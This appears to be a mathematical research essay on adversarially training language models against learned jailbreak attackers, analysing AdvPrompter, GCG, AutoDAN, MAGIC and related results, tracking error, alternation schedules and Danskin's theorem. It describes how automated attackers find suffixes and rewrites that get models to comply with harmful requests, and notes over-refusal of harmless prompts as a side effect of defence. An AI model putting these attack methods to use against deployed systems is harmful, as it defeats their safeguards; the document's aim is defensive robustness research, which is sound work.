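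$$W - V_1 = \underbrace{(W - W_R)}_{\text{restriction}} + \underbrace{(W_R - V^*_K)}_{\text{amortization}} + \underbrace{(V^*_K - V_K)}_{\text{imperfect fitting}} + \underbrace{(V_K - V_1)}_{\text{finite sampling}}$$

None of the four terms can be negative. Here is an invented example with $K$ = 1,000:

| | Average loss | Drop from the row above | Source of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst allowed input | 5.0 | | |
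| Worst readable input | 4.2 | 0.8 | Restriction |
| Best possible attacker of this size, 1,000 tries | 3.9 | 0.3 | Amortization |
| Trained attacker, 1,000 tries | 3.4 | 0.5 | Imperfect fitting |
| Trained attacker, one try | 2.1 | 1.3 | Finite sampling |

The attacker falls 2.9 short of the worst case, but only 0.3 of that is an amortization gap in the strict sense. A larger attacker might recover that 0.3, more training might recover another 0.5, and more tries would recover most of another 1.3. None of these would reduce the remaining 0.8, which comes from requiring the text to be readable. Whether that 0.8 matters depends on which inputs are allowed. If a filter blocks gibberish before it reaches the defender, unreadable inputs were never allowed, so the readability rule excludes no valid attacks.

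The split only makes sense for a finite number of tries. With unlimited sampling, the amortization gap would disappear, because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. Even an untrained model would eventually write the worst suffix, though it would take about as long as trying suffixes at random.

Imperfect fitting also includes tracking error, which arises when the defender has changed since the attacker's last update.

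### Why the gap is more dangerous for a defender

An autoencoder and a defender both train on a lower bound, but the autoencoder raises its bound and the defender lowers it. In simplified form, the two objectives are

$$\max_\theta\ \big[\log p_\theta(x) - \text{gap}(\theta)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\ \big[W(\theta) - \text{gap}(\theta)\big]$$

For the autoencoder, the gap is a penalty. For the defender it's a discount, and training can lower the right-hand objective by making the gap larger. Suppose that each model can move from its current parameters to one of two alternatives, A or B:

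| | Autoencoder: $\log p$ | Gap | Bound | Defender: worst-case loss | Gap | Attacker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | −90 | 2 | −92 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| A | −89 | 2 | −91 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B | −88 | 7 | −95 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Training the autoencoder selects A, which has the highest bound. B is a slightly better model, but A's $\log p$ is guaranteed to be at least −91. Training the defender selects B, which has the lowest attacker's loss. The defender's training loss has more than halved, but its worst-case loss has gone up. The attacker's loss guarantees only that the worst-case loss is at least 1.0, while the defender needs an upper bound.

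For any update, the change in worst-case loss equals the change in the attacker's loss plus the change in the gap. In B, the worst-case loss rises by 0.2 (−1.4 + 1.6). So training against a learned attacker lowers the worst-case loss only if the gap grows by less than the attacker's loss falls, which can't be determined from the training loss alone.

The penalty can even help an autoencoder. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) treats the encoder's error as a regularizer, since it counts against any decoder whose codes are hard to predict. Shu, Bui and colleagues weakened encoders by adding noise to their inputs during training, which forces the encoders to make similar predictions for similar pictures. The average log-probability of unseen MNIST pictures under the model rose from −86.93 to −86.46, and it also improved on the two other datasets tested. A defender gets no comparable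 benefit, because a weaker attacker finds fewer of the defender's flaws.

There is good evidence that models adapt to the network they train with. Cremer and colleagues measured how well the best possible Gaussian fits each image's true distribution of codes. On MNIST, it fell 1.43 nats short of a perfect fit in the model trained with Gaussians and 24.6 nats short in the model trained with the flexible $q$. The decoder trained with Gaussians had evidently adapted so that a Gaussian could describe its codes. The same pressure has the opposite effect on a defender, pushing it towards parameters whose worst inputs the attacker can't produce.

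This has already happened with image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 classifier that scored 95.1% against a one-step attack and 0.0% against a seven-step attack had a low training loss and a huge gap. Paulus and colleagues saw a milder version with language models. After they fine-tuned Vicuna-7b on their attacker's prompts, that attacker's first-attempt success on validation requests fell from 43.3% to 0.9%. When they trained the attacker further against the new defender, its success rate recovered to roughly a third of what it had been against the original model. The defender had become more robust, but by much less than the drop to 0.9% suggests.

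Refitting the attacker reveals any part of the gap that comes from an outdated fit, but not the restriction term. For example, if an attacker writes only readable suffixes, a defender could become perfectly safe against them while getting worse against unreadable ones, and repeated refitting would not reveal the problem.

### What AdvPrompter's success rates suggest

AdvPrompter is one of the few learned attackers whose results have been published alongside those of per-example searches on the same requests. The figures below are for Vicuna-7b and come from the April 2024 version of the paper. Paulus and colleagues called the results "state-of-the-art" in that version's abstract, but "highly competitive" in the version published at the ICML conference in 2025. The requests come from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. The attacker was trained on 60% of them, and another 20% form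 the test set.

| Attack | Tries | Success on training requests | Success on unseen requests | Perplexity of suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, a search per request | 1 | 99.1% | – | 92,471 |
| AutoDAN, a search per request | 1 | 92.7% | – | 83 |
| AdvPrompter | 1 | 56.7% | 33.4% | 12 |
| AdvPrompter | 10 | 93.3% | 87.5% | 12 |

A direct reading of the table, which may be too simple, splits the loss into three steps. Requiring readable text lowers attack success by 6.4 points (99.1 to 92.7), replacing the search with one output from a trained model lowers it by another 36.0 (92.7 to 56.7), and moving to unseen requests lowers it by 23.3 more. Ten tries recover almost all of the loss. On this reading, AdvPrompter's main weakness against Vicuna-7b was that a single sample is often bad, and the amortization gap itself was small.

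That may well be right, but the table can't establish it, because the decomposition is about loss and the table reports success rates. If an attack succeeds exactly when the loss exceeds 2, a search that reaches 2.1 on every request and an attacker that reaches 1.9 have success rates of 100% and 0%, though their losses differ by only 0.2. If the search reaches 6.0 and the attacker 2.1, both rates are 100% and don't show the difference of 3.9. Against another defender, Pythia-12b, both searches and ten tries of AdvPrompter all reached 100% on the training requests, so those rates can't reveal a gap of any size. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) makes a related point, that giving each attack its own success rate reveals differences in quality that a single-try success rate hides. The paper's method picks out pairs of similar attacks with very different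 rates to learn from the contrast.

The three methods also solved different problems. GCG has no readability term. AutoDAN has one, but its suffixes had a perplexity of 83, compared with 12 for AdvPrompter's, so AutoDAN was working under a looser readability limit. Paulus and colleagues also gave extra weight to the first words of the defender's answer, which AutoDAN doesn't do. The 6.4-point difference between GCG and AutoDAN could be due to the readability term or just a weaker optimizer. Across the six defenders they tested, that difference ranged from 0 to 15.1 points.

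The measured gap also depends on the judge. By keyword matching, GCG's universal suffix beat AdvPrompter's first attempt on unseen requests by 3.3 points, 36.7% to 33.4%. Under a stricter judge, which gives partial scores to responses such as harmful details told as a story, they scored 46.0% and 22.7%, so the gap was seven times as large, at 23.3 points. Paulus and colleagues didn't apply the stricter judge to the per-request searches, so the 36.0-point difference might change by a similar amount.

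Most importantly, nobody knows the true maximum. GCG's 99.1% success rate on Vicuna-7b left little room for improvement by that measure. On the chat version of Llama 2, however, GCG reached only 23.7% and AutoDAN 20.9%. AdvPrompter, first trained on suffixes found against another model, roughly matched them with one try (23.4%) and doubled their success rates with ten (48.4%). A gap measured against those searches would have been about zero or negative, but the true gap can't be negative. *ProAdvPrompter* (Di et al., 2025) then reported 99.68% within ten tries on the same defender with a better-trained attacker. Di et al. changed the prompt template and filtered the training data, so the comparison isn't clean. But it suggests that imperfect fitting explained much of AdvPrompter's shortfall on Llama 2, and that the per-request searches were far from the worst case.

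A better measurement would copy the autoencoder experiments. It would hold the defender fixed and compare losses on a sample of requests, with the attacker and a per-request search under identical limits on length and readability. Some of the searches should start from the attacker's own best output. If a search always keeps the best input so far, it can't end below its starting point, and the measured gap can't be negative. Writing $\hat{W}_R$ for the average loss that the search reaches,

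$$0 \;\le\; \hat{W}_R - V_k \;\le\; W_R - V_k$$

The measured gap is therefore an underestimate, and a stronger search would only raise it. A large gap shows that the attacker falls far short of the worst case, but a small gap may only mean that the search missed the same strong attacks as the attacker.

### Narrowing the gap with samples and search

Drawing more samples is the simplest remedy. Consider again an attacker that writes an input with loss 3.0 with 70% probability and one with loss 1.0 otherwise. The expected loss of the best of $k$ tries is

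$$V_k = 3 - 2 \times 0.3^k$$

which is 2.4 for one try, 2.82 for two and 2.95 for three. The gain shrinks quickly, and no number of tries gets past 3.0. If a third input has a loss of 4.0 and the attacker practically never writes it, sampling leaves a gap of 1.0.

AdvPrompter's results on unseen requests follow a similar pattern. An attacker with a 38% chance per try on 88% of requests, and no chance on the other 12%, would succeed on 33% of requests at the first try and 87% within ten, close to the measured 33.4% and 87.5%. The chance of success surely varies more smoothly across real requests. Still, with these numbers, further tries would add less than one point, and Paulus and colleagues found that success levelled off at around ten. By then the remaining failures are mostly requests for which the attacker can't produce a working attack, so more sampling doesn't help.

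The samples also have to differ. Always taking the most likely token produces the same suffix every time, so extra tries add nothing. Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which adds variety, but at a high temperature the text drifts away from what the attacker has learned. Beam search, which follows several drafts at once to find a more probable suffix, gave no advantage. This makes sense because the attacker's most probable suffix may not be the most damaging one.

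Wallace and colleagues compared two ways of using an attacker, an internal OpenAI model that was given instructions but no attack training. In one, the model wrote each attempt independently, so it couldn't use earlier failures to improve later attempts. In the other, it tested drafts on the defender and revised them before submitting. With an equal number of calls to the defender, revising succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of calls.

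A trained attacker can also guide a conventional search. For example, a faster version of AutoDAN takes its candidates from AdvPrompter. Paulus and colleagues found that this version needed one or two rounds of scoring per token, compared with an average of four for the original AutoDAN, but they tested it on only 20 requests. The search scores every candidate on the actual defender, so it can correct the attacker's mistakes on a particular request. This reduces the amortization, fitting and sampling terms. The restriction term remains unless the search drops the readability limit.

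The same remedy appeared earlier in work on autoencoders. Cremer and colleagues point to methods that start from the encoder's prediction and then optimize it for each picture, and they attribute the better training results to a smaller amortization gap. Rohleff and Schropp go further and use the encoder only to propose samples. They draw $K$ samples per patient and give more weight to those that fit the patient's data well relative to how often the encoder proposes them. Under their assumptions, the upper bound on the gradient error then shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ however badly the encoder was trained, although a poor encoder makes the error larger for any given $K$.

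No such guarantee exists for the worst prompt, because a single string that the attacker almost never proposes can determine a maximum but has less effect on an average. A defender that trains on the best of ten outputs, or on outputs improved by a short search, still minimizes a lower bound, but a tighter one. Generating a few extra outputs with a fast attacker takes little compute.

### Unseen requests

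An attacker's gap can be small on its training requests and large elsewhere. Cremer and colleagues found this pattern in encoders, which overfitted more than decoders. Their enlarged encoder had a clearly worse bound on unseen Fashion-MNIST pictures than a smaller encoder with a flexible output, although the two models fit those pictures about equally well. A bigger attacker may therefore narrow the gap more on its training requests than on new ones. Shu and colleagues' noise reduced this problem on two of their three datasets. It cut the inference gap for unseen MNIST pictures from 8.54 to 6.34 nats, but the gap rose slightly on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters.

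AdvPrompter seems to overfit less than its first-try results suggest. Its success rate fell from 56.7% on training requests to 33.4% on unseen ones at the first try, but only from 93.3% to 87.5% within ten tries. The attacker could therefore still write a working suffix for most unseen requests, but was less likely to write it first. Generalization to new requests need not be the main limit on a learned attacker. In the more recent *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), a trained attacker did about as well on held-out harmful behaviours as on those it had trained on, although the held-out ones were slightly easier.

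## Attackers that must follow a changing defender

An attacker can also become weaker on requests it already handles well, because the defender keeps changing during training. Baluja and Fischer's transfer tests showed that the solution mapping $x^*_\theta(x)$ depends on the defender's parameters θ as well as on the example $x$. If the attacker receives only the example, everything it has learned about the defender is stored in its own parameters φ, and each defender update makes that information slightly more outdated.

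### Tracking error

To measure tracking error, the shortfall that comes from an outdated fit, write $V(\theta, \phi)$ for the average loss that attacker φ causes on defender θ. Suppose that fitting the attacker to an earlier defender $\theta_s$ gave $\phi_s$, and that the same procedure would give $\phi_t$ on today's defender $\theta_t$. Then

$$\text{tracking error} = V(\theta_t, \phi_t) - V(\theta_t, \phi_s)$$

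Here is an invented example with two exploits, A and B. The defender has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, which sets the share of its capacity that goes to resisting A instead of B. Its loss is 4(1 − θ) on A and 4θ on B. Training starts at θ = 0, so the attacker learns to write A every time.

| θ | Loss on A (the attacker's loss) | Loss on B | Worst-case loss | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
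| 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Up to θ = 0.5, training against A halves the worst-case loss. Beyond that point, the loss the attacker causes keeps falling, but the worst-case loss rises again because B is now the stronger exploit and the attacker never writes it. At θ = 1, the attacker is useless and the defender is as vulnerable as it was at the start. A real defender may be able to patch B without reopening A. In that case, a second round of fitting the attacker and training the defender would close B too, but if both exploits started out equally strong, the worst-case loss wouldn't fall until training had closed both.

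The need for refitting depends on how far the defender has moved. Suppose that moving θ by a distance $d$ changes the loss on any input by at most $Kd$. An attacker that found the exact maximum at $\theta_s$ then falls short at $\theta_t$ by at most

$$2K\,\|\theta_t - \theta_s\|$$

because the loss on its own input can have dropped by $K$ times the distance, and the loss on some other input can have risen by as much. The best input may switch abruptly, as it does from A to B at θ = 0.5, but missing the switch costs little at first. At θ = 0.51 the tracking error is only 0.08. Nobody knows $K$ for a language model, though, and a short fine-tuning run can turn compliance into refusal.

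### Showing the attacker the current gradient

A developer can give the attacker the defender's current state as part of its input instead of refitting the attacker. In the two-exploit example, one bit indicating whether the loss is currently higher on A or on B would be enough. For a large network, no practical attacker can take all of θ as input, but it can take a summary that changes when θ does.

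Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, tried this on CIFAR-10 images with three attackers. Each is a convolutional network that outputs a change to every pixel, with a final layer that keeps each change within about 8 on the 0–255 scale. The image-only attacker receives just the image. The gradient attacker also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, computed with the classifier's current weights. The two-step attacker runs the gradient attacker once, computes a new gradient at the altered image, and runs the same network again.

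They trained each attacker together with a 34-layer classifier for 100 epochs, updating both networks on every batch. They then attacked the finished classifiers with projected gradient search to measure robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under attack.

| Training against | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step search | Robust accuracy, 100-step search | Seconds per epoch |
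|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (standard adversarial training) | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | 1,311 |
| Image-only attacker | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | 294 |
| Gradient attacker | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 618 |
| Two-step attacker | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 805 |

Training against the image-only attacker gave the classifier no protection. Also giving the attacker the gradient raised robust accuracy above 50%, higher than with standard adversarial training, and each epoch took about half as long. However, clean accuracy was 1.5 to 2 points lower.

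Jiang and colleagues took the 47.04% baseline from earlier work instead of training it themselves, so part of the margin on CIFAR-10 may come from differences in the training set-up. On CIFAR-100, they trained their own baseline and the order was the same, with 23.75% for standard training, 28.67% with the gradient attacker and 31.03% with the two-step attacker.

Tracking error plausibly explains why the image-only attacker failed. Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues report that training was severely unstable without the gradient. But the gradient would also help against a classifier that never changed, because a known one-step attack takes the gradient's sign and scales it to the perturbation limit. Training an image-only attacker against a frozen classifier would separate the two effects. The gradient attacker must still have learned more than the one-step attack, because the classifier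 that Mądry and colleagues trained against that attack failed completely under a multi-step search.

The two better attackers were still strong when training ended. The two-step attacker reduced its own classifier's accuracy to 52.71%. This is lower than the accuracy under the 20-step search and close to the 52.12% under the 100-step search, so the attacker had largely kept up with the classifier as it changed.

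A larger attacker is not necessarily better. Xiong and Hsieh's recurrent network has only 120 parameters, but it receives a new gradient at each of ten steps. Training a wide residual network against it on CIFAR-10 raised the lowest accuracy across their attacks from 45.13% under standard training to 45.98%. For a smaller classifier, the lowest accuracy rose from 40.75% to 42.89%. An earlier convolutional attacker with about 500,000 parameters did worse than standard training on both classifiers, reaching 44.19% and 34.27%. The recurrent attacker roughly doubled the training time. Its gains are much smaller than those of Jiang and colleagues, so the margins in the table above may not be typical.

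### What could replace the gradient for text

The direct equivalent for a language model would be a gradient over tokens. For a 30-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000, that gradient has 960,000 entries, which describe the effects of tiny changes that an attacker can't make. Paulus and colleagues argue that such local information is of limited use when tokens are discrete. Their attacker receives only the request when it writes a suffix.

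An attacker can also learn about the current defender from its replies. The attacker in *Learning to Attack and Defend* reads the whole conversation so far, including the defender's replies, before it writes its next prompt, whereas an earlier attacker plans every turn in advance. It receives a reward for each turn, and the conversation ends early if the judge's score exceeds 0.9. If the defender has learned to refuse exploit A since the last attacker update, the attacker can read the refusal and try exploit B with no change to φ. GPT-Red can do the same when it tests drafts on the defender.

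But a reply carries much less information than a gradient. A refusal shows that one prompt failed but gives little sign of what would have worked. With two exploits to try, the attacker needs at most two attempts. With hundreds it may need many, and it must still be able to write the exploits it has stopped using. Unlike the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, none of these text experiments isolates the value of the information.

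### Refitting AdvPrompter to a hardened defender

Paulus and colleagues ran their defence experiment on both Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7B. On Mistral, an attacker without such information almost always failed after the defender changed. They paired the attacker's 2,000 prompts with refusals and fine-tuned Mistral on the pairs for one epoch. The old attacker's success rate within six tries then fell from 95.2% to 2.1% on its training requests and from 93.3% to 1.9% on validation requests. On the first try, its success rate on validation requests fell from 58.7% to zero.

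They then resumed training the attacker, this time against the hardened Mistral. The attack was now roughly a third as effective as it had been against the original model, the same ratio they found for Vicuna-7b. A third of 58.7% is about 20%, so on this rough estimate, about 20 of the 58.7 points that the old attacker lost were tracking error, and only the other 39 were an improvement in the defender.

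Even the 39 points may overstate the defender's robustness, because the attacker continued from its old parameters and one trained from scratch might have found different exploits. The keyword check may also have missed some successful attacks, since it counts phrases like "I'm sorry" as refusals and fine-tuning taught Mistral to use them. Mistral's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed (59.4% to 59.1%), but MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

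Paulus and colleagues ran only this one cycle and left repeated alternation to future work.

### Choosing an update schedule

Whether alternation works can depend on how long each training phase lasts. In the two-exploit example, suppose the defender moves θ by 0.1 per step to reduce its loss on the attacker's current choice, and the attacker refits at the end of each phase.

| Defender steps between refits | Where θ ends up | Worst-case loss at the end of a phase |
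|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 0.1 of 0.5 | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| 3 | Alternates between 0.3 and 0.6 | 2.8 and 2.4 |
| 10 | Alternates between 0 and 1 | 4.0 |

With ten steps per phase, every phase ends with a training loss of zero, and the defender never improves.

Updating both models on every batch avoids long phases, but the updates can circle the solution without reaching it. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with the function $f(u, v) = uv$, where the defender chooses $u$ to make the product small and the attacker chooses $v$ to make it large. The solution is (0, 0). Starting from (1, 0) with steps of 0.0001, simultaneous gradient updates trace a near-circle that very slowly spirals outward, since each step of size η multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. At η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 37% per turn. If the defender and attacker alternate single steps instead,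 the path no longer spirals outward, but it still circles the solution.

Jiang and colleagues blame the inexact inner solution, and a small change to the example supports them. If $v$ ranges from −1 to 1 and the attacker moves to its best value before every defender step, the defender minimizes $|u|$. Then $u$ moves straight towards zero and stays within one step of it.

#### Freezing each side in turn

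Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, train an attacker that rewrites requests. It disguises harmful requests, and rewrites harmless ones so that they look suspicious. Because ordinary chat models often refuse to write attacks, the attacker first learns from a collection of existing rewrites. Reinforcement learning then trains the defender for 15 steps with the attacker frozen, the attacker for 15 steps with the defender frozen, and so on for 200 steps. To test whether it helps to keep updating the attacker, Wen and colleagues trained another defender against the initial attacker, frozen throughout. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

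| | Original model | Attacker frozen throughout | Attacker trained in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of WildJailbreak attacks | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% |
| Compliance with harmless requests that look like attacks | 99.2% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| Compliance with harmless requests from XSTest | 94.0% | 81.2% | 94.5% |

Training the attacker made the defender more helpful, but slightly easier to attack. For Llama-3.1-8B the trade was steeper. The WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time with the frozen attacker and 28.1% with the trained one, while compliance with harmless requests that look like attacks was 68.0% and 95.6%. A moving attacker therefore seems to have worked mainly as a cure for over-refusal, at least on these benchmarks. But WildJailbreak is a fixed collection of attacks, and nobody fitted it to either defender, so it can't reveal tracking error. (AdvGame, an earlier system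 with two separately trained models, offers another comparison of fixed and trained attackers.)

Wen and colleagues also tested the final attacker against several models. It succeeded on 58.0% of requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. It succeeded on only 9.0% against the defender it had trained with, slightly less than the untrained attacker's 10.5%. Wen and colleagues also compared attackers and defenders from different stages with each other, and concluded that the two sides approached an equilibrium.

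Other attacks show that many exploits remained when the learned attacker stopped finding them. The same defender complied with 13.4% of a different set of harmful requests when they were unaltered. TAP, a tree search that uses a language model to propose prompts, raised that to 35.6%, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies, raised it to 54.7%. When a planning system attacked over several turns, at least one of its ten strategies worked for 85.4% of the requests, down from 94.9% for the original model. These attacks had many more attempts than the learned attacker, which rewrote each request once, so the difference isn't all tracking error.

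#### Giving the attacker a lead

An attacker that falls too far behind the defender may be unable to catch up. Both MAGIC and *Learning to Attack and Defend* use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attacks on the same request and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If the defender blocks them all and every attack earns the same reward, the attacker learns nothing from that request. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trains the attacker alone before joint training, so that the defender doesn't dominate.

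*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) also gives the attacker more updates than the defender. In each of 12 rounds, a 14-billion-parameter attacker trains twice on newly generated attacks, and then a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini, trains once. The attacker stayed ahead in all three runs. Its success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% early in training to about 40% at the end, and the share of requests it could learn from rose from 39% to 89%.

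The attacker may stay ahead as much because the defender learns slowly as because the attacker adapts quickly. Each defender update used at most 64 successful attacks, and no comparison run used a different ratio. A persistently high attack success rate is also a mixed result, because the defender keeps facing attacks that work but hasn't learned to stop them.

Tava measures the attacker's progress separately, by testing it against a frozen copy of the original defender. First-try success against this copy rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 81%. Because the copy doesn't change, the rise can't be explained by the defender getting worse. Measuring tracking error would take a third test, comparing the current attacker with a refitted one, both against the current defender.

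### When the defender's problem is the inner one

Standard adversarial training chooses one θ and then lets the attacker respond to it. Wen and colleagues reverse the order. In their game the attacker writes a prompt $x'$, and the defender reads it and picks a response $y$. If $\ell(x', y)$ measures the harm, the idealized problem is

$$\max_{x'}\ \min_{y}\ \ell(x', y)$$

Their target is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never writes, and the attacker chooses the prompts that work best against those responses.

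Wen and colleagues prove that a defender at this equilibrium gives only safe responses, provided that every prompt has at least one safe response, such as a refusal. Their proof doesn't involve the attacker. The best response to a prompt scores at least as well as a refusal, and a defender that sometimes gave a worse response could raise its average score by always giving the best one. The theorem describes a defender that already gives the best response to every prompt, while MAGIC's defender trains only on the prompts its attacker writes. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable and that their alternating scheme only approximates it.

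The order of the two problems can change the answer. If the defender in the two-exploit example could choose θ after seeing the exploit, it would pick θ = 1 for A and θ = 0 for B, and its loss would be zero. With a single θ for both, the lowest loss it can guarantee is 2. A language model can answer different prompts differently, so the two orders give the same answer if one set of parameters can produce the best response to every prompt. When patching one exploit weakens the defence against another, the reversed problem makes the defender look safer than it is.

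The order also affects the training schedule, because the inner player should be close to its optimum before the outer player moves. In standard adversarial training, this means refitting the attacker after every small defender update. MAGIC's formulation instead means training the defender almost to completion against each frozen attacker, which in the two-exploit example leads to θ = 1 and a worst-case loss of 4. MAGIC's equal phases are a compromise between these schedules. Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for training on the attacker's output, gives the defender's gradient only when the attacker's problem is the inner one. With MAGIC's order, it would give the attacker's gradient.

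## What Danskin's theorem says about the defender's gradient

When training the defender on an adversarial input, the developer computes the gradient with that input held fixed. This gradient measures how the loss on that text changes with θ, but not how the attack would choose a different text if θ changed. Including that effect would require differentiating through the whole attack, and a search that swaps tokens is not differentiable. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives conditions under which the gradient without that effect is still the correct gradient of the worst-case loss.

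### The theorem and why it holds

For one example $x$, write $W$ for the worst-case loss and $X^*$ for the set of inputs that reach it:

$$W(\theta) = \max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x') \qquad\qquad X^*(\theta) = \arg\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x')$$

The theorem requires the allowed set $A(x)$ to be compact. For pictures, this means that the range of allowed pixel values is bounded and includes its end points. The loss must be continuous, and its gradient with respect to θ must exist and vary continuously with both θ and the input. Then $W$ has a slope in every direction $d$ in which θ might move:

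$$W'(\theta; d) = \lim_{t \to 0^+} \frac{W(\theta + td) - W(\theta)}{t} = \max_{x' \in X^*(\theta)} d \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x')$$

The inner product $d \cdot \nabla_\theta L$ is the rate at which the loss on one input changes as θ moves along $d$. If several inputs tie for the largest loss, the worst-case loss changes at the rate of whichever one rises fastest, or falls slowest if they all fall. If there is only one maximizer $x^*$, then $W$ has an ordinary gradient, which is the gradient of the loss at that input:

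$$\nabla W(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^*)$$

Suppose the defender has one parameter, θ, and the attacker has two allowed inputs. The loss on the first is 3.0 and falls by 1 per unit increase in θ, while the loss on the second is 2.5 and rises by 4. The worst-case loss initially falls at rate 1, as the theorem predicts from the first input alone. The second input doesn't affect the worst-case loss until θ has increased by 0.1, when both losses are 2.9.

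The proof is short when the allowed set is finite. Losses change continuously, so any input whose loss is below the maximum stays below it for a small enough step. So close to θ, $W$ is the maximum over only the inputs tied for the highest loss. Their losses all start from the same value, so the one that rises fastest determines the new maximum.

An infinite set needs more care, because the maximizer itself can shift slightly with every small step. $W$ can't rise more slowly than the loss on any tied input, since it equals that loss at the start and is never below it. For the other direction, let $x_t$ be a maximizer after a step of length $t$. This input was already allowed before the step, so $W(\theta) \ge L(\theta, x_t)$, and therefore

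$$W(\theta + td) - W(\theta) \;\le\; L(\theta + td, x_t) - L(\theta, x_t)$$

The right side involves a single input and is roughly $t$ times the slope of the loss at that input. Because the set of allowed inputs is compact, a subsequence of the inputs $x_t$ converges to an allowed input as $t$ shrinks, and by continuity this input is a maximizer at θ. The slope of $W$ therefore can't exceed the largest slope of the loss among the maximizers.

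Danskin's theorem is often shortened to the statement that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the optimum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states it this way and adds that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the search for the optimum is inexact. The short form also omits the case where several points tie for the maximum.

### Whether prompts meet the conditions

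Danskin's theorem applies to text even though tokens are discrete, because only θ has to vary continuously. The set of inputs must be compact and the loss must be continuous in the input, and both conditions hold automatically when the set is finite. The possible suffixes of 30 tokens are far too many to search, but they form a finite set. Suffix length must be limited to guarantee that a worst suffix exists. For example, if a suffix of $n$ tokens had a loss of $1 - 1/n$, a longer one would always do more damage. In practice, the defender's context window sets a limit.

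The loss must also be smooth in θ. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their image classifiers break this condition because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero. They argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version of the theorem that allows for such kinks. Many language models come closer to meeting the condition because they use smooth activation functions. Models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks are an exception, because a tiny change in θ can switch the route and make the loss jump.

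The choice of loss also matters. The log-probability of a fixed harmful answer changes smoothly with θ, but a judge's verdict on the defender's single most likely response can change only abruptly, when a different token becomes the most likely one and the response changes.

Training on prompts does not meet the theorem's condition of exact maximization. The theorem uses gradients at true maximizers, and we cannot confirm that a practical search has found one. Mądry and colleagues suggest applying the theorem to a smaller set in which the input found is the maximum, but the conclusion then holds only for an attacker confined to that set. They also drew a conclusion from the theorem that doesn't follow, so even an attacker that always found an exact maximizer would not guarantee progress.

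### The corollary and its error

Their corollary concerns a single maximizer $\bar{x}$, whether or not others tie with it. As long as the gradient there isn't zero, the corollary makes

$$-\nabla_\theta L(\theta, \bar{x})$$

a descent direction for $W$, meaning that the worst-case loss falls for all sufficiently small steps that way. If this were true, one exact attack per example would always be enough.

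The proof uses the direction $d = g$, where $g$ is the gradient at $\bar{x}$, rather than the descent direction $-g$. The maximum in Danskin's theorem includes $\bar{x}$, so the slope of $W$ along $g$ is at least $g \cdot g$, which is positive. The worst-case loss therefore rises along $+g$, and Mądry and colleagues conclude that it falls along $-g$. This conclusion would follow if $W$ were smooth, because the slope of a smooth function changes sign when the direction reverses. But at a tie $W$ can have a kink and rise in both directions.

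*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) pointed out the error and gave a counterexample. Cevher, a co-author, gives the simplest case in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023). Suppose the loss is $\theta x'$, with $x'$ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every allowed input gives a loss of zero, so all of them are maximizers. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ at $x' = 1$ is 1, so according to the corollary, lowering $\theta$ should reduce $|\theta|$. It can't, because $|\theta|$ is already at its minimum of zero.

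The two-exploit defender has the same property at θ = 0.5, where the losses on A and B are both 2.0 and their slopes are −4 and 4. Training on A raises θ, which increases the loss on B.

In both cases θ is already at the minimum, so no direction could have helped. The error matters more when a good direction exists and training takes a different one. Suppose the defender has two parameters, and inputs 1 and 2 tie for the largest loss, with gradients

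$$g_1 = (1,\ 0) \qquad\qquad g_2 = (-0.5,\ 1)$$

Their inner product is −0.5, so a step against $g_1$ raises the loss on input 2. The table gives the rates of change for four possible steps.

| Step | Input 1 | Input 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against $g_1$: (−1, 0) | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Against $g_2$: (0.5, −1) | +0.5 | −1.25 | +0.5 |
| Against their average: (−0.25, −0.5) | −0.25 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
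| Against their shortest combination: (−0.31, −0.46) | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 |

Training on either input alone raises the worst-case loss, although the losses on both inputs could fall together. If these losses are linear in θ, the worst-case loss keeps rising however far θ moves, and a smaller learning rate doesn't prevent it. Latorre and colleagues also stress that their counterexample holds for any learning rate.

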